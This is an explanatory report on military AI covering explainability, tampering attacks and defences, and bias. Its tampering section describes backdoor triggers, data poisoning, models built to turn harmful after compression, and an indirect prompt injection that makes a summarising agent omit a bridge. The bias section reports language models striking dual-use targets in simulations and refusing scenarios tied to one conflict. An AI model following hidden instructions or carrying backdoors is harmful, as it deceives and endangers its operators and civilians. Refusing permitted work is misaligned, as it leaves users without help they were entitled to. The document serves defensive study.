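Some explanations do help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the model's answer differed from the one a person would probably have given. These improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate.

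A likely reason for the mixed results is that many explanations add little to what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies on this basis. Explanations helped people detect deceptive writing, but they helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because in that task they added hardly any information readers lacked. If the same is true of the drone, an enlarged picture of a gun barrel that the analyst had missed would be useful, but a sentence saying that the vehicle "has a military appearance" would not. Showing how uncertain each label is may be better still, since Marusich and colleagues report that this information improved people's decisions in their 2024 experiment.

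### Can tested performance replace explanation?

If explanations are often unreliable or unhelpful, an army might rely on test results instead. The UK Ministry of Defence takes roughly this position in JSP 936, its AI directive. Its argument has four steps:

1. For some useful systems, it is impossible to explain an individual decision in terms people understand.
2. Whether it is responsible to use a system depends on how well it performs and how much risk it carries.
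3. Testers can measure performance and overall risk without explaining individual decisions.
4. It can therefore be responsible to use a system whose individual decisions nobody can explain.

The directive still requires project teams to work out what each group needs to understand, and to limit a system's behaviour in ways that make its risks easier to measure, for instance by restricting where or when it operates. Few people deny that some decisions cannot be explained, though Goodfire's research may reduce their number. Critics mostly doubt that tests can measure enough, or that performance is all that matters.

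One objection is that performance figures do not cover new conditions. Browne and Bailey warn that a model may pass a prototype trial in an operational environment, the seventh of nine levels on the Pentagon's usual scale of technical readiness, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A test on familiar photographs would not reveal that a classifier relied on roads, but an explanation that scored each part of the image might. Photographs of vans in fields would reveal it too, but somebody has to think of taking them. Explanations seem most valuable as a guide to what to test next. They can be useful for this even if some are wrong, because the new tests will show which ones were.

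Legal decisions often concern one case, so a performance figure that describes many cases may not be enough to support them. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. A model detects 19 of them but also mislabels 2 per cent of the 980 civilian vehicles, or about 20. It classifies about 98 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, yet only about half of those it labels "military" are military. A commander needs more evidence before attacking one of them, and a second look through a better camera would probably be more useful than an explanation of the model.

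Unexplainability also makes accidents hard to investigate, because an error rate does not show why a particular error happened. Bailey (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, compares a human driver with a self-driving car. A driver who must choose between hitting a child and crashing can justify the choice to a jury, but nobody can find a comparable justification in a neural network's parameters.

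This comparison overstates how reliable human explanations are. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason. Investigators can also run the drone's model a thousand times with small changes to the image, which they cannot do with a driver. For an image classifier with good records, the problem is therefore smaller than Bailey suggests.

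Unexplainability is a larger problem for agents, whose actions depend on a long history and on random choices. Lindsey writes that investigations into recent incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable if doing so makes them harder to scrutinise. A low error rate would not answer this objection, because someone still has to account for the errors that occur.

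Medicine has had the same debate. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should often value accuracy above explanation, as they already do with drugs. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The comparison is weaker for armies, because human bodies change little from year to year, while an enemy may repaint its tanks because drones have learned to recognise them.

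A medical case also shows how good test results can mislead. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how researchers in the 1990s had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model and sent them home would have endangered them. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers rejected the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, along with other errors that nobody could see.

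The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and that these are often as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data. This is good advice for predicting when an engine will fail, but it is harder to follow when the input is a photograph.

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief can be justified if it comes from a reliable process, even when the believer cannot give reasons for it. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this view to medical AI in 2021, and it supports the ministry's position. A standard objection to reliabilism is that any belief comes from many processes at once, some more reliable than others. When the drone labels a van in a snowy field, it is using a process for labelling vehicles on all terrain, but also a less reliable process for labelling them on snow. To know which error rate applies, the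 army has to know that snow affects the model's reliability. The army does not need a reason for each label, but it does need some understanding of what causes the errors in order to interpret its test results.

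## Tampering

Tampering is deliberate interference with a model's data, parameters or inputs to change what the model does. An enemy might slip false photographs into the surveillance drone's training set, alter the model's parameters before delivery, or paint tanks so that the drone labels them as farm vehicles. Researchers usually study theft of the model or its data alongside tampering, because a stolen copy helps an attacker prepare these attacks.

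### Why learned models are exposed

Developers often cannot patch a learned model the way they patch ordinary software. The model also learns its rules from data, often supplied by strangers, so anyone who changes that data can change the rules.

Large inputs also help attackers. A simplified version of the drone's model might add up a million brightness values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001. If random noise shifts every value up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If an attacker instead shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that its weight favours, the total moves by 10, a thousand times as much, yet a person would barely notice the change to the image. Real neural networks are more complex, but they respond to small input changes enough like sums do to have the same weakness. A model that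 copes well with dust and sensor noise can therefore still fail under attack.

Cryptographers can often prove that an encryption method is secure under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks. Engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a better attack may defeat them.

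### The NIST taxonomy

The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker knows and controls. The three main goals it lists for attackers are the traditional ones in computer security, although it uses "privacy" where most security engineers say "confidentiality".

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Stage | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
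| Data poisoning | Training data | Training | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor (hidden trigger) | Training data or parameters, then an input | Training and use | Mainly integrity |
| Model poisoning | Parameters | Training or supply | Integrity or availability |
| Evasion | Inputs | Use | Integrity |
| Indirect prompt injection | Documents a language model reads | Use | All three |
| Extraction | Queries to the model | Use | Confidentiality |

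For generative models, NIST adds a fourth goal, enabling misuse, which covers jailbreaks.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Black-box attacks are harder, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically fool an image classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model and design an attack against it, because attacks that work on one model often work on another. An enemy cannot normally send queries to an army's drone but might recover one that has crashed, so the army should plan for white-box attacks.

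### Poisoned training data

A contractor who mislabelled thousands of the drone's photographs at random would lower its accuracy, and testers would probably notice. Mislabelling a single type of armoured car would be harder to detect, because the overall accuracy would hardly change.

The known cases of tampering are civilian. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after release, because users had poisoned it through their conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. Both systems kept learning from public input after release. An army can avoid that danger by not letting its models learn after deployment, but then they cannot adapt to changes such as the enemy repainting its vehicles.

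In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Working for the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

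The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor when the researchers trained existing models further, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

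This is good evidence against measuring poisoning as a percentage of training data, but it does not show that 250 documents would compromise a model in military use. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive. The leading models of 2026 are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

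Even so, the result suggests that spot checks are a weak defence. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million, an inspector who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one. Automatic filters that remove unusual examples can check every document, but they work best when the poisoned documents are numerous and look different from the rest.

Provenance checks can detect files that were changed after a data set was published. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash, a short check value, for each file and publishes the list of hashes. A developer who downloads the files recomputes the hashes and rejects any file that doesn't match. This catches pictures replaced by someone who bought a lapsed web address listed in the data set, but not pictures that were already false when the publisher computed the hashes. Strict checks also leave developers with less data,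 because they have to discard material whose origin they cannot establish.

Some defences guarantee that a limited amount of tampering cannot change a result. Engineers could split the drone's 80,000 photographs into 101 parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. If 80 models label a vehicle "military" and 21 label it "civilian", an attacker would have to change at least 30 votes to reverse the result. Each false photograph affects only one model, so 29 false photographs could not reverse it, though a larger attack could. But each model would learn from only about 800 photographs and would probably be much less accurate.

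### Hidden triggers and altered parameters

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. If a few hundred of the drone's training photographs showed tanks with a certain symbol and were labelled "civilian", the model might learn that the symbol means "civilian". It would still label tanks without the symbol correctly, so the army's acceptance tests would miss the backdoor unless the test photographs happened to include the symbol. In face recognition experiments, ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings have worked as triggers.

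To find a backdoor, defenders can search for a small pattern that pushes every image towards one label, or look inside the model for units that respond to such a pattern. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most of these methods assume a fixed pattern and were designed for older image classifiers. A more basic problem is that, without some assumption about the attack, defenders can't distinguish a backdoor from a feature the model learned naturally, because both are patterns that predicted a label in training, like the symbol on the tank and the road under the civilian van.

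An attacker who controls a model's parameters can tamper with it without poisoning any data. Many developers adapt a model that another company trained, and backdoors can survive both adaptation and safety training. Researchers have also built language models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful after a widely used form of compression, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. Small drones often carry compressed models, so an army needs to test the compressed version it will use.

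Buyers can use a hash or digital signature to check that nobody has altered the parameters since the supplier signed them, but not that the supplier trained the model honestly. They also cannot find a backdoor just by reading the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its outputs can do. For the surveillance drone, this might mean that an analyst looks at the picture itself before any report goes to commanders.

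### Inputs crafted to cause errors

An evasion attack changes only what the model receives in use. Researchers measure how well a model resists such attacks by its worst-case error within a permitted change to the input:

*R*(*f*) = average over (*x*, *y*) of max over δ in Δ of **1**[*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*]

*f* is the model, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and Δ is the set of permitted changes. The bracket equals 1 if the model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. An image therefore counts as an error if any permitted change makes the model mislabel it. If Δ contains only "no change", the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

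Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they usually find upper and lower limits on *R* rather than its exact value. Suppose they attack the drone's model on 1,000 photographs and cause errors on 450. The worst-case error is then at least 45 per cent, since a better attack might cause more errors. If they also prove mathematically that, for 300 of the photographs, no permitted change can cause an error, the worst-case error is at most 70 per cent.

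Many published defences looked strong only because their developers had tested them against weak attacks. Two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting crafted inputs, and another team later defeated 13 defences by designing a new attack for each. A supplier's robustness figure therefore means little unless skilled people who knew how the defence worked have tried to break it.

In the best-known physical test, in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier they had trained for the experiment identified it as a speed-limit sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. DARPA (2019) cited the altered sign when it explained why it had set up a research programme on such attacks, but wrongly described the classifier as software "used by a self-driving car".

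Physical attacks are less reliable than digital ones because distance, angle and light alter the pattern that reaches the camera. Jiajun Lu and colleagues found in 2017 that an earlier kind of altered stop sign fooled a detector only from some positions. Later attackers designed patterns to survive such changes. The camera on a drone flying at 500 to 1,500 metres through dusty air is harder to fool than one on a car passing a sign, although a tank has much more surface to paint than a sign.

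### Training on attacks, and certified bounds

The most established defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training software searches a set of small changes, defined by the developers, for the one most likely to make the model mislabel an image. It then trains the model on the changed image with its correct label. Training takes several times more computation because of the search, and the finished model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images. The model also has little protection against kinds of change that the developers left out of the set.

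Randomised smoothing provides a certified bound, a size below which no change to an image can alter the label it receives. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them, and returns the most common label. If there are two labels and the winner would get a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, the bound is σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations (1.28 for 90 per cent). The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values.

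With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 90 per cent, the bound is 0.64. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the bound, so the guarantee covers faint alterations spread across the whole picture but not a sticker. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a certificate for small patches in 2020, but engineers must assume a maximum patch size to use it. Smoothing is also slow, since the drone might have to run its model hundreds of times per image, and the noise lowers the model's accuracy.

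Formal verification, which checks a network's arithmetic mathematically, can prove similar properties without adding noise. It remains too expensive for large models.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in the material. Suppose an agent summarises captured emails for an intelligence officer, and one email contains an instruction not to mention a certain bridge. If the agent complies, the attack has damaged the summary's integrity. Other hidden instructions might make the agent forward files to an outsider, which harms confidentiality, or start an endless task, which harms availability.

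Tampering becomes more dangerous as agents can do more. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from Army network sensors and automatically act against intruders. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, quotes an Army official warning that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". Intruders inevitably influence some of what network sensors record, so these agents would have to read text written by the enemy.

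Attackers can also repeat an attack until it works. If a hidden instruction works once in 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, an enemy who sends 5,000 messages has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attacks may therefore be good enough against accidents or casual mischief but not against a state.

Developers can mark outside text as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. This takes little effort, but the model may still follow some of them. A stronger method is to use separate models for reading and acting. One model, with no access to tools, reads the captured emails and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a date, a grid reference and a number of vehicles. Another model, which can send orders, sees only the completed form. A hidden command cannot pass through a field that accepts only numbers.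 But the form also loses anything that doesn't fit its fields, such as a hint that the writer was being sarcastic, and it doesn't stop false numbers from getting through.

### Extracting the model or its data

Attackers can use a model to learn about its training data. Training lowers the penalty on the examples a model has seen, so an unusually low penalty on a particular photograph suggests that it was in the training set. This could expose a hospital patient or reveal that an army's aircraft had photographed a secret base. Attackers can also estimate what share of the training data had some property, such as showing a particular type of tank, which would hint at what the army was preparing for.

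Attackers can also use a model's answers to train a copy. Even if the copy has different parameters, they can practise evasion attacks on it. Limiting the number of queries or watching for suspicious ones slows copying, but a patient attacker can get round both. Neither measure helps once the enemy has recovered a drone carrying the model. The army then has to rely on ordinary precautions such as encrypting the parameters.

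Differential privacy is the main defence for training data. It adds noise during training so that the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most *e*^ε when one record is added or removed. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns almost nothing about any single record. Small values of ε reduce accuracy, however, and organisations often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of more than 300 million, although the real protection is usually better than this bound. Differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying the model, and experiments suggest it does little to hide the overall make-up of the data.

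### From the laboratory to the battlefield

DARPA's first large effort in this field, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), aimed to build defences against broad classes of attack rather than one attack at a time. It produced a public testbed called Armory, which DARPA (2021) described as letting researchers test their defences repeatedly against known attacks under varied conditions. According to DefenseScoop (2024), a DARPA official called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art" and said that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the programme's tools. "State-of-the-art" compares these defences with others and is little evidence of how well a drone would cope with an enemy.

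DARPA regards that question as open. Its later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is based on the premise that researchers have mostly tested attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational risks remain "largely unknown". The lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that no army has fooled an enemy's drone in this way, because an army that had done so would have good reason to keep quiet.

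SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and then drones in realistic exercises. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the development process. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the Pentagon's AI office, describes how separate reviews can miss such attacks. Security testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither considers what a malicious pattern in front of the camera would do.

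The ground vehicles carry colour cameras and laser scanners, while the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. Extra sensors should help, since paint that fools a colour camera may not change how a tank appears to a thermal one. But Vassilev and colleagues report that models combining several kinds of input can still fail when an attacker alters just one, unless developers train them specifically to resist this.

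Results may take some time. In May 2026, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. BAE Systems had received $3.9 million a few months earlier, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported. Neither announcement gives success rates for attacks.

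### Is robustness improving?

Image classifiers have slowly become harder to fool. One standard test uses small pictures and lets an attacker change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Worst-case accuracy on it rose from about 44 per cent for a leading 2018 model to 74 per cent for one that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. The best accuracy on the same pictures, unaltered, is close to 100 per cent. The test covers only faint changes, so its results are a poor guide to how classifiers perform against paint or netting.

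Language models seem to be improving faster. Vassilev and colleagues judged in March 2025 that models were still highly vulnerable to users who tried to override their instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hidden instructions succeeded about 1 per cent of the time in its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a web-browsing agent, which it said was still a meaningful risk. But developers are giving agents more tools and outside text to read, so the total danger could grow even as each attack becomes less likely to succeed.

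Training may have limits. According to one theoretical result, if a model has any nonzero probability of behaving in an unwanted way, there are prompts that will trigger that behaviour. The result does not establish how hard such prompts are to find, and making them hard to find is still very useful. But the result suggests that an army should limit what an agent can do rather than rely entirely on its good behaviour.

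### Camouflage and decoys

Armies deceived each other long before AI. In 1944 the Allies used inflatable tanks to mislead German observers about where they would invade, and armies kept using observers afterwards. One could argue that a pattern painted to fool an AI system is just another form of camouflage.

Civilian evidence partly supports this. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had been unsure about, and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, not the mathematical methods in research papers. An enemy facing the surveillance drone might likewise find a net or mud easier to use than an optimised pattern, and more likely to work against the next model the army installs.

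But a pattern designed for one model differs from a camouflage net in two ways. An enemy with a captured drone can test thousands of patterns in private, and the best one will probably work against every drone that runs the same model. The pattern also doesn't hide the tank from a human analyst who looks at the picture, but the analyst may never look, because the drone has labelled the tank "civilian" and there are hundreds of other vehicles to check.

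The comparison with camouflage and decoys fails for attacks on training data and on language models. Camouflage deceives an observer during an operation, while a poisoned photograph can corrupt a model years earlier, in a contractor's office, and stay hidden through every test. A hidden instruction can also give orders to an agent, whereas a decoy gives none to the person who sees it. An army's long experience of deception should help it deal with painted tanks, but offers much less guidance on how to check 80,000 photographs or what an agent should be allowed to do after reading an enemy's email.

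## Bias

A model can mislabel vehicles from one region far more often than vehicles from another, even if no enemy has tampered with it. Systematic errors like this are bias in the broad sense, which includes errors that vary by place or type of case as well as by group of people. Engineers, diplomats and politicians also use the word for other things, which causes some of their disagreements.

### Four meanings of the word

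Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is too high or too low on average. If a district contains 100 military vehicles and the fictional surveillance drone repeatedly counts about 290, its count has an upward bias of about 190. This can happen even if the drone makes mistakes equally often on everybody's vehicles.

Unequal error rates are a separate problem. The drone might wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military in most regions but 5 per cent in one where people drive old lorries.

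Calling a difference in error rates unfair is a moral judgement that it harms people without a good enough reason. A higher error rate over snow wrongs nobody if the snowfields are empty, but a minority living there would have a grievance if the army had never bothered to photograph their vehicles.

Developers can also deliberately make a model favour one kind of answer. An army that fears a missed tank more than a false alarm could make the training penalty for missed tanks ten times the penalty for false alarms. The model would then flag more vehicles as tanks, including more civilian vehicles.

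In a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) found no agreed definition of bias among states or experts. They suggested using the term for skewed performance that leads a system to behave in unjustifiably different ways depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class. A longer 2025 SIPRI report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, also limits the term to unintentional bias. These definitions suit diplomats, because the states that raise the subject are worried about discrimination. Engineers need the wider sense, because they use the same tests to find errors in snowy scenes and errors on lorries used by a minority, and often don't know at first which they have found.

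### How bias gets into a model

The drone's military photographs came mostly from the army's own exercises and its civilian ones from public roads nearby. Suppose people in a distant mountain region drive lorries with canvas covers. Such lorries are rare in the civilian photographs but common in the military ones, so the model learns to treat canvas as a sign of an army vehicle. Blanchard and Bruun give a similar example, in which a system for recognising protected buildings treats Western church architecture as typical of civilian buildings everywhere.

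Labels can be biased even when the photographs are representative. The drone's contractors labelled a vehicle "military" if it visibly carried a weapon, so they would have given that label to a pick-up carrying hunters with visible rifles. The model learns this mistake, and testers who label their own photographs by the same rule will not notice it, because they will count "military" as the right answer. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn of systems that treat any group of armed men as a target, though in some cultures people carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate.

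The army wanted to know whether the vehicle belonged to the enemy, and the contractors used the weapon as a proxy for that. Developers often have to use proxies because they cannot observe the real thing. Bruun and Bo imagine a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Deleting sensitive information from the data doesn't solve this problem. Even if the drone's developers removed every mention of the mountain region, the model could still recognise the region's vehicles by their canvas covers.

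Design choices also affect bias. Training lowers the average penalty over all the photographs. If one photograph in ten comes from the mountains, cutting the error rate there by nine percentage points improves the average only as much as cutting it by one point everywhere else. A model that cannot do both will tend to be more accurate on the majority. Developers can make the error rates more equal by giving the mountain photographs extra weight.

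Earlier decisions can also feed back into the data. Suppose two districts have the same share of military vehicles, but last month the army flew 60 missions over the first and 40 over the second. If each mission finds one military vehicle, the records will show 60 sightings in the first district and 40 in the second. Dividing sightings by missions would show that the districts are alike. But if an officer assigns the next 100 missions in proportion to sightings, the split will repeat, and the new records will seem to confirm that the first district is more dangerous. If the officer sends every mission to the first district, the new records will contain no sightings from the second. Blanchard and Bruun make the same point about past surveillance data, which can accurately record where an army found its targets and still reflect where the army chose to look.

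### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose the drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The model detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. In a second region with the same mix of vehicles, it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles detected | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
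| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 198 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 95% |

About two in three alarms are false in the first region, and about five in six in the second. Overall accuracy barely reflects this, because 99 per cent of the vehicles are civilian and the model labels most of them correctly. A program that labelled every vehicle "civilian" would be 99 per cent accurate without detecting any tanks.

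The share of alarms that are correct is

*v* = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of vehicles that are military (the base rate), *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of civilian vehicles that the model wrongly flags. Most of the trouble here comes from the low base rate. Half of the drone's training photographs showed military vehicles. If its supplier tested the model on a similar half-and-half collection, with *t* at 95 per cent and *f* at 2 per cent, 98 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The army would then find that only 32 per cent were correct over real roads, although the model had not become any worse at recognising either kind of vehicle.

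### Measures of fairness that conflict

Researchers have proposed several ways to check whether a model treats groups equally. Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate in each group. Predictive parity requires the same share of alarms to be correct in each group. A related measure, calibration, requires a given score to mean the same thing in each group. For example, if a model scores how likely vehicles are to be military, 80 per cent of those scoring 0.8 should be military in every group.

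An imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all of these when base rates differ. Rearranging the formula above gives

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

If two regions have the same *t* and *v* but a different *p*, they must have a different *f*, except in cases such as a model that raises no false alarms.

For example, suppose 10 per cent of vehicles near a contested border are military, compared with 1 per cent in a quiet province. In both places, the model detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones, so it satisfies equalised odds. Yet 84 per cent of its alarms are correct at the border and only 32 per cent in the province. To make alarms in the province equally reliable without missing more military vehicles, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate there to 0.18 per cent. The model would then be 11 times as likely to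 wrongly flag a civilian vehicle at the border as one in the province.

Alexandra Chouldechova derived this formula in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores the same year. They were responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The program's maker replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, so no imperfect rating could have satisfied both sides. The records could also be biased, because they depended partly on whom the police chose to arrest.

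The result does not make every disparity unavoidable. The two regions in the table have the same base rate and detection rate, so the mathematics does not require the second to have more false alarms. Drivers there are worse off because the model is worse at recognising their vehicles.

### Which measure matters in war

SIPRI observes that no treaty or customary rule of the law of armed conflict expressly mentions bias. But the law requires armies to treat people and objects differently depending on whether they are military or civilian, so statistical parity is a poor standard for targeting. If tanks make up a larger share of vehicles in one area than in another, an army could flag the same share of vehicles in both only by ignoring tanks in the first or flagging more civilian vehicles in the second.

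The share of correct alarms matters most for the principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on military targets, and for the related duty of precaution, which requires commanders to verify targets. If only 16 per cent of alarms are correct, an alarm may be a good reason to send another drone, but it is a very poor reason to attack. Even at 84 per cent, about one alarm in six is false.

Armies must also take constant care to spare civilians, and the false-alarm rate for each region shows the extra danger the system creates for people living there. For the rule against excessive civilian harm, the relevant figure is the number of civilians the system misses. SIPRI gives the example of a system that uses phone activity as a sign of civilian presence. If the system assumes one active phone for every two people, it will count 40 people in a poor village with 200 residents and 20 phones.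 A commander relying on that count would greatly underestimate the harm of an attack.

Whether such an error is unlawful depends partly on whether the army could have foreseen it. SIPRI argues that negligence may be enough to breach the duty of precaution, even if nobody intended the harm. An army that has measured a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in one region can hardly claim later that it could not have foreseen errors there. An army that declines to measure the rate should not escape responsibility, although states have not agreed on how much testing the law requires. The rule against "adverse distinction", which forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, clearly covers the treatment of prisoners, but states disagree about whether it covers targeting.

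SIPRI based these conclusions on published literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. The legal reasoning doesn't need field data, but without it the report cannot establish how common or how large these biases are. Data can also go out of date quickly. According to one of the report's few figures, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, so a system trained on peacetime images might overlook more people as the war went on.

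Collecting more data about the people who live where the system will operate could reduce bias, but SIPRI warns that this may require more surveillance of them. Most of the experts it consulted would also keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as weapons depots, because judging what people are doing depends heavily on local custom. A simpler precaution for the surveillance drone would be to show the analyst how often alarms from each region have been correct.

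### Tests of bias in conflict

Tests of civilian systems have found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. There is much less public evidence about military systems, and most of it comes from simulations using general-purpose language models.

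Drinkall designed the *Red Lines* simulations partly to look for regional bias. In each one, six copies of the same model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air conflict. The copies chose from 30 actions, including five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 each played ten games set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Only the regional setting changed, so any difference between regions that was too large to be chance must have been caused by the setting.

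The choice of model had a statistically significant effect on strikes against civilian targets, but the region did not. Strikes against dual-use targets did vary by region. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini struck them 82 per cent more often in the Middle East and 56 per cent more often in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA struck them 48 per cent more often in Eastern Europe.

These estimates are rough because each model played only ten games in each region. The confidence interval for Gemini's 82 per cent runs from 25 to 165 per cent, and a modest regional effect on civilian strikes could easily have gone undetected. Drinkall also left the countries unnamed to isolate the effect of the region, so the simulations could not reveal hostility towards a particular nation. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have made all the models more likely to use force.

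*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. The three closed commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict. No model refused any from the former Soviet region, although Li and colleagues considered those just as violent. They attribute the refusals to developers' filters for sensitive topics. That is plausible, but the scenarios came from different wars, so something else about them may have triggered the refusals. Either way, a staff officer could find that a planning tool worked in one theatre and refused to help in another.

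It is hard to tell from such differences alone whether a model is biased. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models make choices on behalf of states, cautions that its country-level results are not evidence of bias against any state. States differ in their weapons and situations, so a good adviser would not give them all the same advice. Testers first need to define what an unbiased answer would be, as *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) does.

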